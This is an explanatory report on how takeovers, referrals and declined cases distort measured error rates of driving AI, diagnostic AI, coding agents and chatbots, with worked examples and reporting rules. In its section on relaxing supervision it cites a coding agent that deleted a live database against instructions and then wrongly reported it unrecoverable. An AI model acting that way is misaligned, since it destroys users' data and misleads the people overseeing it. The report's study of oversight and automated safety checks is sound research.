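The calculation assumes that strict supervisors would take every case that lenient ones take. This could be false if, for example, one group takes over mainly at junctions and the other mainly near trucks. The 40 additional harms would then be the net result of two differences, and dividing by 4,000 would not give the harm rate of any real group of cases. Random assignment also matters, because if lenient supervisors worked mostly at night, some of the additional harms might be due to darkness.

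Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out what such data can establish in general. They treat the assignment of a supervisor as an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects who handles a case but has no other connection with how the case turns out. They show that the data can give an exact answer for all cases, but only if the effect of a stricter supervisor on the chance of a takeover is unrelated to any hidden danger in the case.

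That assumption is unlikely to hold for takeovers. All supervisors will leave a clearly safe case alone and take over in a clearly dangerous one, so they differ mainly in the cases in between. Without any other information about the cases, the exact formula gives a harm rate of 1 percent in the example, or 1,000 harms in all 100,000 cases. Lenient supervisors saw only 50 harms in the 99,000 cases they left to the AI, so 950 of the remaining 1,000 cases would have to end in harm. That is possible, but the data contain no evidence for it. Chen and colleagues also consider the conditions for an exact answer too strong, and derive ranges for when those conditions fail.

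Combining the records of several groups can make these ranges narrower. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggested comparing the AI only with the most lenient decision-maker, and D'Amour explains that the method of Ben-Michael and colleagues improves on this. Combining records helps when one group's decisions reveal more of the harmful outcomes and another's reveal more of the harmless ones. In this example, the lenient supervisors' record contains more of both, so adding the strict supervisors' record doesn't narrow the range.

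Using existing differences between supervisors has an ethical advantage over random retention, because nobody has to tell a supervisor to let a dangerous case continue. But a company that found the pattern in the table would still have to act on it, since the lenient supervisors allowed 40 harms that strict ones would probably have prevented.

For driving, the main obstacle is the number of crashes needed. Waymo counted only 18 actual contacts of any severity in the 6.1 million miles of its 2020 study. If the company had divided that driving equally between strict and lenient safety drivers, each group would have had about nine contacts, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. A company could instead compare more frequent events, such as running a red light or coming within a second of a collision, but it would then be estimating the rate of those events, not of crashes.

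### Matching the design to the question

| Design | Data it needs | What it recovers | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The AI's hidden answer on every handed-over case, and the correct answer | The AI's error rate on all handoffs | The AI's actions would change what happens next |
| Random retention | Outcomes of randomly chosen handoffs that the AI finished | The AI's harm rate on all handoffs eligible for the draw | The harm is too serious to allow, or staff take cases back |
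| Threshold comparison | The score that triggers deferral, and outcomes on both sides of the threshold | The AI's error rate, and the effect of handing over, at the threshold | Cases are far from the threshold, or people take over without a rule |
| Inverse-probability weighting | Features of every case, each kind's chance of being kept, and outcomes of kept cases | The AI's performance on all cases | The AI never keeps some kinds of case, or supervisors react to something the log omits |
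| Supervisor differences | Randomly assigned supervisors who take over at different rates, and outcomes of kept cases | The AI's harm rate in cases that only strict supervisors take | Every supervisor would take over, or the groups react to different dangers |

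## How does medical research count the cases an AI declines or refers?

Medical researchers had a similar counting problem before AI, because patients in trials switch treatments and some tests give no usable result. Their standard remedy is to set the list of patients at the start and keep everyone on it. This stops difficult cases from dropping out of the record, but it doesn't show how an AI would do alone.

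### Intention to treat and intention to diagnose

An intention-to-treat analysis counts patients in the group the trial assigned them to, even if they later switch treatment. Suppose a trial assigns 100 patients to tablets. Twenty get worse and switch to surgery, and 10 of them die. Of the 80 who stay on tablets, 4 die. Excluding the patients who switched, the death rate is 5 percent. Intention to treat includes them and gives 14 percent, which is the death rate for a policy of starting with tablets and operating if they fail. Like the team rate, it includes what happened after the handoff. It doesn't show how many of the 20 would have died on tablets alone.

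The counterpart for diagnostic tests, called "intention to diagnose", keeps patients in the calculation when their test is unreadable or inconclusive. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends listing these results separately and then counting each one as an error (a missed case if the patient has the disease, a false alarm if not).

Suppose an AI tests 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a disease, and declines to give a result for 120 of them.

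| AI's result | Patients with the disease | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 72 | 40 |
| No disease detected | 8 | 760 |
| Declined | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the test detects. If we drop the declined cases, it is 72 out of 80, or 90 percent. If we count them as errors, it is 72 out of 100, or 72 percent. Counting them as errors also lowers specificity, the share of healthy patients whom the test clears, from 95 to 84 percent.

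The lower sensitivity, 72 percent, is fair if the clinic sends the declined patients home without follow-up. If it sends them all to a specialist, 92 of the 100 patients with the disease get there, along with 140 healthy people. If the AI had to answer every case, it would detect between none and all of the 20 patients with the disease it declined, so its sensitivity would be between 72 and 92 percent. The 90 percent figure again assumes that the missing cases are like the rest.

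The choice also changes results in real studies. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a meta-analysis by Schuetz and colleagues of CT scans of the heart's arteries. Calcium deposits can make a section of these arteries unreadable. Across 26 studies, pooled sensitivity fell from 98.2 to 92.7 percent when the unreadable results were included. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* applied the rule to a chatbot, counting ChatGPT's inconclusive answers about ovarian masses as errors in its main analysis.

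### Unreadable images in eye screening

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized it to make a diagnosis without a clinician checking the images, a first for an AI in any field of medicine. The evidence came from a trial funded by IDx-DR's maker and reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

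The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, and 892 completed it. Forty had no usable grading from the human experts whose judgment served as the correct answer. IDx-DR rejected the photographs of another 33 because their quality was too poor, which left 819 people in the main analysis. IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 people in this group who had more than mild disease. The experts also found more than mild disease in 10 of the 33 people whose photographs IDx-DR rejected.

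| How the 33 rejected cases count | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 89.5% (556 of 621) |
| As errors | 83.2% (173 of 208) | 86.3% (556 of 644) |
| As referrals to an eye doctor | 88.0% (183 of 208) | 86.3% (556 of 644) |

Counting the rejected cases as errors would have lowered sensitivity to 83.2 percent, below the trial's target of 85 percent. The trial would probably still have succeeded, because it had to rule out a sensitivity of 75 percent, and the 95 percent interval around 83.2 percent runs from about 78 to 88 percent.

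Abràmoff and colleagues called their analysis "intent-to-screen", but it included only people with a valid result from both IDx-DR and the experts. They calculated a worst case for the 40 people without an expert grading, which lowered sensitivity to 80.7 percent, but didn't calculate one for the 33 people the AI had declined.

The choice makes only a few points' difference here because IDx-DR rejected 4 percent of the people with an expert grading. The staff did much to keep that rate low, since they could try three times to get acceptable photographs, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and try three more times. About 65 percent of participants needed only one set of photographs, and 24 percent needed the drops.

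In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) studied 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital. To imitate a busy clinic, they didn't allow eye drops, or new photographs after a rejection. Staff couldn't get a full set of images for 10.5 percent of the patients, and IDx-DR rejected the images of another 26.1 percent. Only 63.4 percent got a diagnosis, a much smaller share than in the 2018 trial, but close to the share who succeeded at the first attempt in that trial. The two studies suggest that the rejection rate depends heavily on how much help the staff can give.

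The patients whose images IDx-DR rejected were 61 years old on average, compared with 46 for those who got a result. They also had smaller pupils and worse eyesight, and IDx-DR rejected the images of about 60 percent of patients whose cataracts obscured the view of the retina. An accuracy figure based only on patients who got a result therefore covers a younger group with healthier eyes.

Hunfeld and colleagues reported that IDx-DR gave the same severity grade as an ophthalmologist's examination in 54.2 percent of the patients it diagnosed, but in only 34.2 percent of all the patients the ophthalmologist examined. Most of its errors overstated the severity of the disease. Ophthalmologists could grade only a small number of the images that IDx-DR rejected, so not all the rejections were errors by the AI. Training also reduced rejections. One medical student's share of rejected images fell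 from 47 percent on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 19 percent after a break of more than six months.

### When radiologists choose which cases the AI sees

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports the results of PRAIM, a German breast-screening study. Two radiologists read every examination, and each could decide whether to use the AI for it. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI, and the control group consisted of the 201,079 women for whom neither did.

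The list of waiting examinations already showed which ones the AI had tagged as normal. Some radiologists read those in the AI software, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They had practical reasons; for example, early versions of the AI software had no tool for enlarging all four images together. As a result, 59.4 percent of examinations in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3 percent in the control group.

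This is selection by use. It lowers an AI's crash rate when drivers use the AI only on easy roads, but here it made the AI look less useful, because a radiologist who uses an AI only for healthy women reduces the number of cancers it can help find. In the raw figures, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group.

The researchers learned about the habit during the study and had to change their analysis plan. For each examination, they estimated the chance that the radiologists would use the AI, based on which radiologists read it and whether it had a normal tag. They then used overlap weighting, which counts each examination in the AI group in proportion to its chance of being in the control group, and vice versa. This gives the most weight to examinations that could easily have gone into either group.

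Suppose two radiologists use the AI for 80 of 100 tagged examinations and 40 of 100 untagged ones. Each tagged examination counts 0.2 if they used the AI and 0.8 if they didn't, so the 80 with AI and the 20 without it both have a total weight of 16. The untagged examinations have a total weight of 24 in each group. The groups with and without AI therefore contain the same weighted mix of tagged and untagged examinations. A pair of radiologists who almost always or almost never use the AI has little influence on the comparison.

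After weighting, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 percent (95 percent interval, 5.7 to 30.8 percent). Weighting also changed the comparison of recall rates, which count the women asked to return for more tests. The raw rates were 44.5 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.4 in the control group, but the weighted rates were 37.4 and 38.3. The normal tags can't explain the higher raw rate in the AI group, because radiologists are less likely to recall a woman whose scan is tagged normal. A more likely reason is that the radiologists who used the AI most differed from those who used it least.

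The researchers, some of whom worked for the AI's maker, tested the method with a placebo analysis, in which the true effect should be zero. The estimate was 0.8 percent, but the interval ran from −9.9 to 11.6 percent, so the test could have missed a bias more than half the size of the main result. Their conclusion that no confounding remained is therefore too strong. Adjusting for age, breast density and earlier screening made no difference, but radiologists may have switched software for images that looked suspicious to them in ways neither the tag nor these factors captured. That would probably make the AI's benefit look smaller than it was.

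PRAIM also partly shows how the AI would have performed alone. Radiologists in the AI group found 1,679 cancers, including 20 among the 154,891 examinations that the AI had tagged as normal. If the AI had cleared those examinations by itself, it would have missed at least these 20. The researchers estimated that detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than in the control group.

The true number of misses could be higher. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 tagged examinations, or 0.23 per 1,000, compared with 0.13 per 1,000 in the AI group. The difference is of borderline statistical significance, and radiologists may have kept the harder tagged examinations for their usual software. But the tag may also have made radiologists in the AI group less careful, so that they overlooked some of the AI's mistakes. Cancers that both the AI and the radiologists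 missed would appear only after longer follow-up.

### What a randomized screening trial measures

In a randomized trial, radiologists can't choose which cases go into each group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. In the other group, two radiologists read each mammogram.

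The main measure in MASAI was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. This makes it possible to count cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the other group (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio of the rates was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. MASAI therefore met its goal of ruling out an increase of 20 percent or more, but didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

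Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent. This is good evidence for introducing the whole arrangement because, apart from chance differences, the groups differed only in how the screening program read their mammograms.

But all these results measure the AI and radiologists together. Suppose the women in the AI group have 100 cancers and together they find 80. The AI might have detected 78 without help, or it might have detected 60 and relied on radiologists for the other 20. The trial's result would be the same, although removing the radiologists would mean missing 2 more cancers in the first scenario and 20 more in the second.

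A trial could measure the unaided rate by adding a group whose mammograms only the AI reads, though that is hard to justify without good evidence that it's safe. Researchers can also score the AI's own answers, as in shadow running. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* did this for a Google system on 115,973 past British mammograms. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1 percent, compared with 43.7 percent for the first radiologist, and its specificity was slightly lower. These figures aren't comparable with MASAI's 80.5 percent, partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months, which gave missed cancers more time to appear. When they ran the system at 12 clinics without letting it affect care, they found that its threshold needed recalibrating, so a good unaided rate on old images may not hold in a new clinic.

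### When an AI reports normal X-rays alone

Some systems report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist and refer the rest. The company Oxipit received the first European approval for this use, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). Here the kept-case rate is useful by itself, because no radiologist checks the images the AI reports. But there are several ways to calculate the error rate.

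*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of AI systems that separate normal from abnormal images. In a Danish hospital study, one system would have reported 130 of 1,529 X-rays as normal, and 10 of those were abnormal. Those 10 are 0.7 percent of all the images. They are also 0.9 percent of the 1,100 abnormal images, which is the figure a hospital needs to know how much disease it would overlook, and 7.7 percent of the system's normal reports, which is the figure a patient with a normal report needs.

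The two measures can rank systems in opposite orders, as counts from the review show:

| Study | Images the AI would report as normal | Abnormal images among them | Share of normal reports that are wrong | Share of abnormal images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 130 | 10 | 7.7% | 0.9% |
| South Korean health screening | 2,526 | 18 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Visa screening in the United Arab Emirates | 936,252 | 749 | 0.08% | 3.8% |
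| Indian healthcare sites | 1,010,825 | 1,011 | 0.1% | 33.3% |

The Indian system missed a third of the abnormal images, yet only 1 in 1,000 of its normal reports was wrong, because nearly all the images were normal. The Danish system missed very few abnormal images, but 72 percent of the images in that study were abnormal. If it performed equally well on a set of images where 5 percent were abnormal, fewer than 0.2 percent of its normal reports would be wrong.

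The share of work an AI takes over is just as easy to misread. The review lists the Danish system as sorting 28 percent of X-rays autonomously, but that figure applies only to normal X-rays. The system would have reported 8.5 percent of all X-rays autonomously.

Another problem arises when a study treats every referral as correct. In Vasilev and colleagues' own Russian study, the AI referred 260,058 of 575,549 X-rays, with no false alarms. That would mean 45 percent of a general screening population had abnormal images, although the review gives a usual range of 1 to 20 percent. Most likely, the study counted every referred image as abnormal. Under that rule, unnecessary referrals can't lower an AI's specificity, and they inflate its sensitivity. The AI missed 290 abnormal images, or 0.1 percent of those the study counted as abnormal. If only 10 percent of all the images were abnormal, it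 missed about 0.5 percent of them.

The error rate also depends on how researchers define "normal", and Nash and colleagues found no agreed standard. Some definitions exclude X-rays with any long-standing change, while an X-ray described as "unremarkable" may show minor ones. An AI's error rate could therefore fall because a researcher chose the looser definition.

Checking the AI becomes harder once it works alone. UK rules currently require a human to sign off each report. Hospitals can compare radiologists' reports to find mistakes, but not if no radiologist reads the image. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI calls normal. The sample would have to be large, because even if radiologists found no errors in 3,000 reports, the upper end of the 95 percent range for the error rate would be about 1 in 1,000.

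### Reporting guidelines and what carries over to driving

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) is the current guideline for studies of diagnostic AI. It adds 18 new or modified items to a general guideline from 2015. Researchers who follow *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* explain how they handled indeterminate results and missing data, and they include a diagram of how participants moved through the study and a table of the AI's results against the correct answers.

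The checklist requires disclosure but doesn't say how to count the cases an AI declines. A study could leave out a third of its patients and still comply if it reported the omission. Readers can redo the calculation only if the table has a row for declined cases, split by whether the patients had the disease.

It also helps to report why there was no result. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* distinguishes missing results, which nobody recorded, from uninterpretable ones, where the test failed, and intermediate ones, which fall between positive and negative. The German hospital's patients without photographs had missing results, and those with rejected photographs had uninterpretable ones. When an AI defers because its confidence is too low, the result is closer to intermediate. Better photography would reduce missing and uninterpretable results but might not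 reduce intermediate ones.

Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues (2025), in *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, go further and ask researchers to choose a counting rule for each kind of disruption before the study begins. An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. In their invented example, 40 patients with lung cancer have a CT scan and 24 of them cough during it. The scan's sensitivity ranges from 30 to 90 percent depending on how the researchers count the coughs. Each rule has a rough equivalent for takeovers:

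| Rule for patients who cough | Sensitivity | Equivalent rule for a driving takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Use the scan's result anyway | 70% | Count the trip's outcome, whoever was driving |
| Estimate the result without the cough | 75% | Estimate what the AI would have done |
| Use only the images from before the cough | 60% | Judge only the driving before the takeover |
| Study only patients who wouldn't cough | 75% | Study only trips that wouldn't need a takeover |
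| Treat a cough as a sign of cancer | 90% | Treat a takeover as a sign of danger |
| Count every cough as an error | 30% | Count every takeover as a failure |

The first rule gives the team rate, and the second gives the unaided rate. Medicine regulators in Europe and the US already require drug companies to state their estimands, according to *The estimands framework*. The practice is not universal. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the main guideline for randomized trials, reports that experts couldn't agree on requiring it.

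Like medical studies, driving studies can decide in advance how to count takeovers, and they can account for every trip that starts under automation. Counting every declined or referred case as an error gives medical studies a worst-case bound that is often tight enough to be useful. The same method works less well for driving, because too many takeovers happen when the AI would not have failed.

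Intention-to-treat analysis applies best to driving systems when researchers assign access at random. They could allow some drivers to use the system for a month, forbid it to others, and count every crash in both groups, including crashes after takeovers and on trips where nobody switched it on. Drivers couldn't make the system look safer by using it only on easy roads, but its effect could look small. If the system halved the crash rate but drivers used it for only a fifth of their miles, and all miles were equally risky, total crashes would fall by 10 percent.

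## Does the same bias affect records of software agents and chatbots?

The same bias affects software agents and chatbots. People choose which tasks to give them, stop them when they go wrong and often fix their work afterwards without telling anyone. An agent's log starts only when someone gives the agent a task, whereas a medical trial can start from a fixed list of patients. The log also often ends before anyone knows whether the work was good.

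### Where handoffs happen

| Handoff | Example | What the agent's log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of task | A programmer makes a risky database change herself | Nothing |
| Approval prompt | The agent asks to run a command, and the user refuses | The refusal, but often not the reason |
| Question from the agent | The agent asks which of two designs to use | The question and the answer |
| Interruption | The user stops the agent halfway through a task | The stop, and any message that follows |
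| Correction | The user tells the agent that its finished code has a bug | A message that may look like a new request |
| Escalation | A chatbot passes a refund dispute to an employee | The transfer, but often not how the dispute ended |
| Quiet repair | A programmer rewrites the agent's code in her own editor | Nothing |

An agent's log is least informative about what happens before the agent gets a task and after it finishes. Yoon (2026), in *How much can you delegate to agents?*, advises programmers to reserve full autonomy for tasks that are easy to check and undo. Her company, PostHog, has an agent that approves code changes but passes any change containing certain keywords to a human. That is sensible, but it makes the agent's error rate poor evidence of how it would handle sensitive changes. If a programmer later fixes the agent's mistake without reporting it, the fix may appear in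 the project's version history, which records every edit, but the history won't necessarily show that the agent was at fault.

### What approvals and interruptions measure

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for the user's approval before it ran commands or changed files. Users approved 93 percent of these requests according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026), and 97 percent according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026). But they rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks.

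The high approval rate could mean that nearly all the commands were harmless, or that users had stopped reading them. To find out, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But if real users tire in the same way, refusals of dangerous commands could fall by about 70 percent during a long session even if the agent's behavior stayed the same.

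Users may also accept an agent's judgment too easily. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code on a statistical analysis. The trial randomized which option the agent favored, and the analysts chose that option 86 percent of the time. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the agent's choices were good.

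Interruptions are the closest equivalent to takeovers in driving. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping) among users with about 10 sessions to around 9 percent among experienced users. The news site The Decoder wrote that experienced users did not intervene "much more often", which is fair for a rise of four percentage points, although the rate nearly doubled.

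Anthropic attributes experienced users' higher interruption rate to the way they supervise. Suppose an agent proposes a wrong command in one of every 20 turns. A new user who checks every command refuses the wrong one and never has to interrupt. An experienced user who has turned off approval prompts interrupts the agent in 5 percent of turns, even though it is equally good in both cases. Experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks, which would raise the interruption rate.

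Many interruptions don't indicate an error. Users most often interrupted Claude to provide missing technical context or corrections (32 percent of cases), and in another 17 percent they did so because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in at least 19 percent, users already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. These interruptions are like a driver taking over to leave the highway. Claude itself classified the reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

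On complex tasks, Claude stops to ask questions more often than users interrupt it. If a new version asked more questions, users might interrupt it less while still doing as much of the difficult thinking.

A falling intervention rate is therefore ambiguous. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. Staff could have been giving Claude easier tasks, working in shorter sessions or paying less attention. But Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which makes a real improvement more likely, because inattention wouldn't normally make more tasks succeed. The success rate still doesn't show how Claude would have done alone, since staff may have helped with some of the successful tasks.

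### Do early errors predict later ones?

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded session in which a coding agent worked on Azure SDK for Java, a set of software tools. The agent failed to read a script because it looked in the wrong location, although an earlier search had shown the right one. Later it reported that the project lacked the login setup for npm, a service that distributes code packages, although it had already inspected code that contained this setup.

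A supervisor who saw the failed read would have had to decide whether to take over, check the agent's later claims more carefully or let it continue. Taking over makes more sense if one error makes others likely.

To test this, Yan and colleagues fitted two statistical models to logs of coding sessions. One used only the context, such as which project the agent was working on and how long the session had lasted. The other, a Hawkes model, could also raise its predicted error rate after each error and let the increase fade with time. They then compared the models on 78 other sessions, which contained 52 errors.

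The model with memory predicted the timing of errors better than the other model, by 10.0 units of log likelihood (90 percent interval, 3.0 to 17.6). Averaged over the 52 errors, that is equivalent to rating each one about 1.2 times as likely as the other model did. Memory also improved predictions in a second dataset, in which agents failed at 270 of 9,017 decisions.

The evidence is preliminary. The researchers selected the sessions, their error labels are provisional, and they had tried other versions of the analysis before choosing the final test sessions. The result also doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because a difficult task could cause both.

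For a safety record, though, it matters only that errors come in clusters. Suppose an agent makes a first error in each of 100 sessions. Users stop it there in 60 of them, and in the other 40 it makes a total of 20 more errors, so the log contains 120. If the 60 interrupted sessions would have gone like the other 40 if left alone, the agent would have made 150 errors. If users stopped the sessions that looked worst, it would have made even more.

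### OpenAI's rate of unaided success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examined how well coding agents do the work of the company's researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October the agents completed, without human intervention, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

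This measure is stricter than a success rate that excludes tasks where a human helped, because it keeps those tasks in the total and doesn't count them as successes. Suppose agents complete 46 of 100 tasks alone, complete 30 more after a researcher intervenes, and fail at 24 without any intervention. Without help, they would have completed between 46 and 76, because some of the interventions may have been unnecessary. The 46 percent is therefore a cautious estimate of how often the agents would succeed alone on these tasks, provided that OpenAI identified successes correctly.

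An earlier OpenAI post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), shows how much the stricter rule matters. Over six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. A success rate that ignored interventions would therefore have been more than twice the unaided rate. In that September post, an AI classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. Its success rates therefore hold for all tasks only if the uncertain ones succeeded about as often as the rest.

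The rate also depends on which tasks researchers hand over. Between August 1 and October 18, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Suppose a team gives its agents only these two kinds of task. If monitoring grows from 10 to 40 percent of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 30 to 47 percent even though the agents haven't improved at either.

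OpenAI partly dealt with this by grouping tasks by how long a person would need. This keeps an increase in five-minute jobs from raising the success rate for longer ones, but three hours of monitoring and three hours of coding still fall into the same group. The company also reported success by type of task and cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better models and better choices of task could both explain the rise. A standardized rate, like the one for Tesla's road classes, would apply October's success rate for each type of task to March's mix of tasks.

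The agents have probably improved a good deal, because their success rate at least doubled in both groups. Changes in what people delegate can also hide progress. If people hand over longer tasks, an agent's overall success rate can stay flat while it improves on tasks of every length. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of individual users who gave OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

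None of these rates covers the tasks researchers kept for themselves. If researchers have 1,000 tasks and hand 300 to agents, a 46 percent success rate means agents complete 138, or about 14 percent of the total. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* instead measures how much of all AI research and development AI does. By that measure, Claude led 26 percent of the work at Anthropic in August, The Rundown AI reports. Leading means completing most of a task under human supervision, and the index weights tasks by human working time. Comparing the 26 percent with OpenAI's 46 percent therefore can't show which company's agents are better.

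### When a chatbot "resolves" a complaint

Suppose 1,000 customers contact a company's chatbot. It passes 400 chats to employees and keeps 600. The company counts a kept chat as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help, and 540 customers do. But 90 of them have given up on the bot and phone the company the next day about the same problem.

| Chats included | Resolved by the company's count | Resolved after subtracting repeat contacts |
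|---|---|---|
| Chats the bot kept (600) | 540, or 90% | 450, or 75% |
| All chats (1,000) | 540, or 54% | 450, or 45% |

The company could advertise a 90 percent resolution rate, although the bot solved the problem for only 45 percent of customers. The bot's unaided rate lies between 45 and 85 percent, because it might have resolved none or all of the other 400 chats if it had kept them.

Intercom has counted a conversation with its customer-service bot, Fin, as resolved when the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for further help after Fin's last answer. It divides the number of resolutions by all the conversations Fin took part in, so chats that Fin passes to an employee lower the resolution rate, while chats that go straight to staff don't affect it.

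Many satisfied customers never confirm that the bot helped, so requiring confirmation would make a good bot look much worse than it is. But customers who give up can also go silent, so a company that treats silence as success may be including failures. It could check by counting how many customers contact it again about the same problem within a week, by any channel.

### Do few incidents justify less supervision?

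A developer's report that an agent caused few incidents under supervision doesn't show how many the supervision prevented. Suppose an agent causes 10 serious incidents a year while users approve each command. If users stop 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, removing the approval prompts would add fewer than two incidents a year, but if they stop 90 percent, removing the prompts would add 90. The best argument for relaxing supervision after such a report is that it wasn't preventing much anyway, and that argument depends on evidence about the supervisors.

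Anthropic had such evidence when it made "auto mode" the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. In this mode, an automated check replaces most approval prompts and blocks commands it classifies as dangerous. The check blocked 89 percent of the commands used in the experiment with testers. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that constant approval requests don't make people behave safely, but pointed out that the check would still have let 11 percent through.

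Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker, because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If, for example, the safety systems flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto-mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode, at 72 per million sessions compared with 63.

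The argument against relaxing supervision is that users do more than answer approval prompts. They also reject plans, interrupt agents and repair their work, and incident counts leave out the harm this prevents. Users may also give an agent riskier tasks once it stops asking for permission, so its old record would no longer apply. And a small number of incidents can include a very serious one. Yan and colleagues cite a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that nobody could recover it. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million agent actions, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

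Anthropic's evidence justifies replacing routine approval prompts with an automated check, because the check did far better than people on the same commands. It doesn't justify removing human review of plans or major changes, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A developer that reported only a low number of incidents, without measuring how many its users had prevented, would have a much weaker case.

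Software developers can sometimes measure what would have happened without a takeover more directly than carmakers can. When a user interrupts a coding agent, the developer could restore a copy of the project from that moment and let the agent continue there, with no access to live systems. Other programmers could then check whether it would have deleted a database, for example, or corrected itself. A chatbot conversation is harder to replay because the bot's next message depends on how a real customer replies. A company would learn more by randomly leaving some low-stakes chats with the bot instead of transferring them to a person, as long as it later checked whether the bot had solved the customers' problems.

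## What do reporting rules require, and what should a report contain?

Companies hold most of the data that could show how an AI would perform without its supervisors, and outsiders see only what companies publish or regulators require them to disclose. The main US driving rule covers serious crashes that happen soon after a takeover. It doesn't cover takeovers that prevented a crash or require the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. A short report could fill both gaps, mainly by adding an independent review of a random sample of takeovers.

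### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA first issued the US reporting rule in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), requires named carmakers, suppliers and operators to report a crash if the automation was on at any time from thirty seconds before the crash until its end. Even a failed attempt to switch it on counts. The duty begins when the company hears of the crash from any source, such as a customer or a news story, whether or not it has checked the facts.

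The order also covers crashes in which nothing touches the automated car, if anyone alleges that its driving contributed. Waymo's published crash comparison leaves these crashes out.

The duties differ between driver assistance, where the human must keep watching, and automated driving systems:

| Result of the crash | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
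| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| Tow-away | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Other property damage above $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| Property damage of $1,000 or less | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month, but only if the car crashed alone or struck another vehicle or object |

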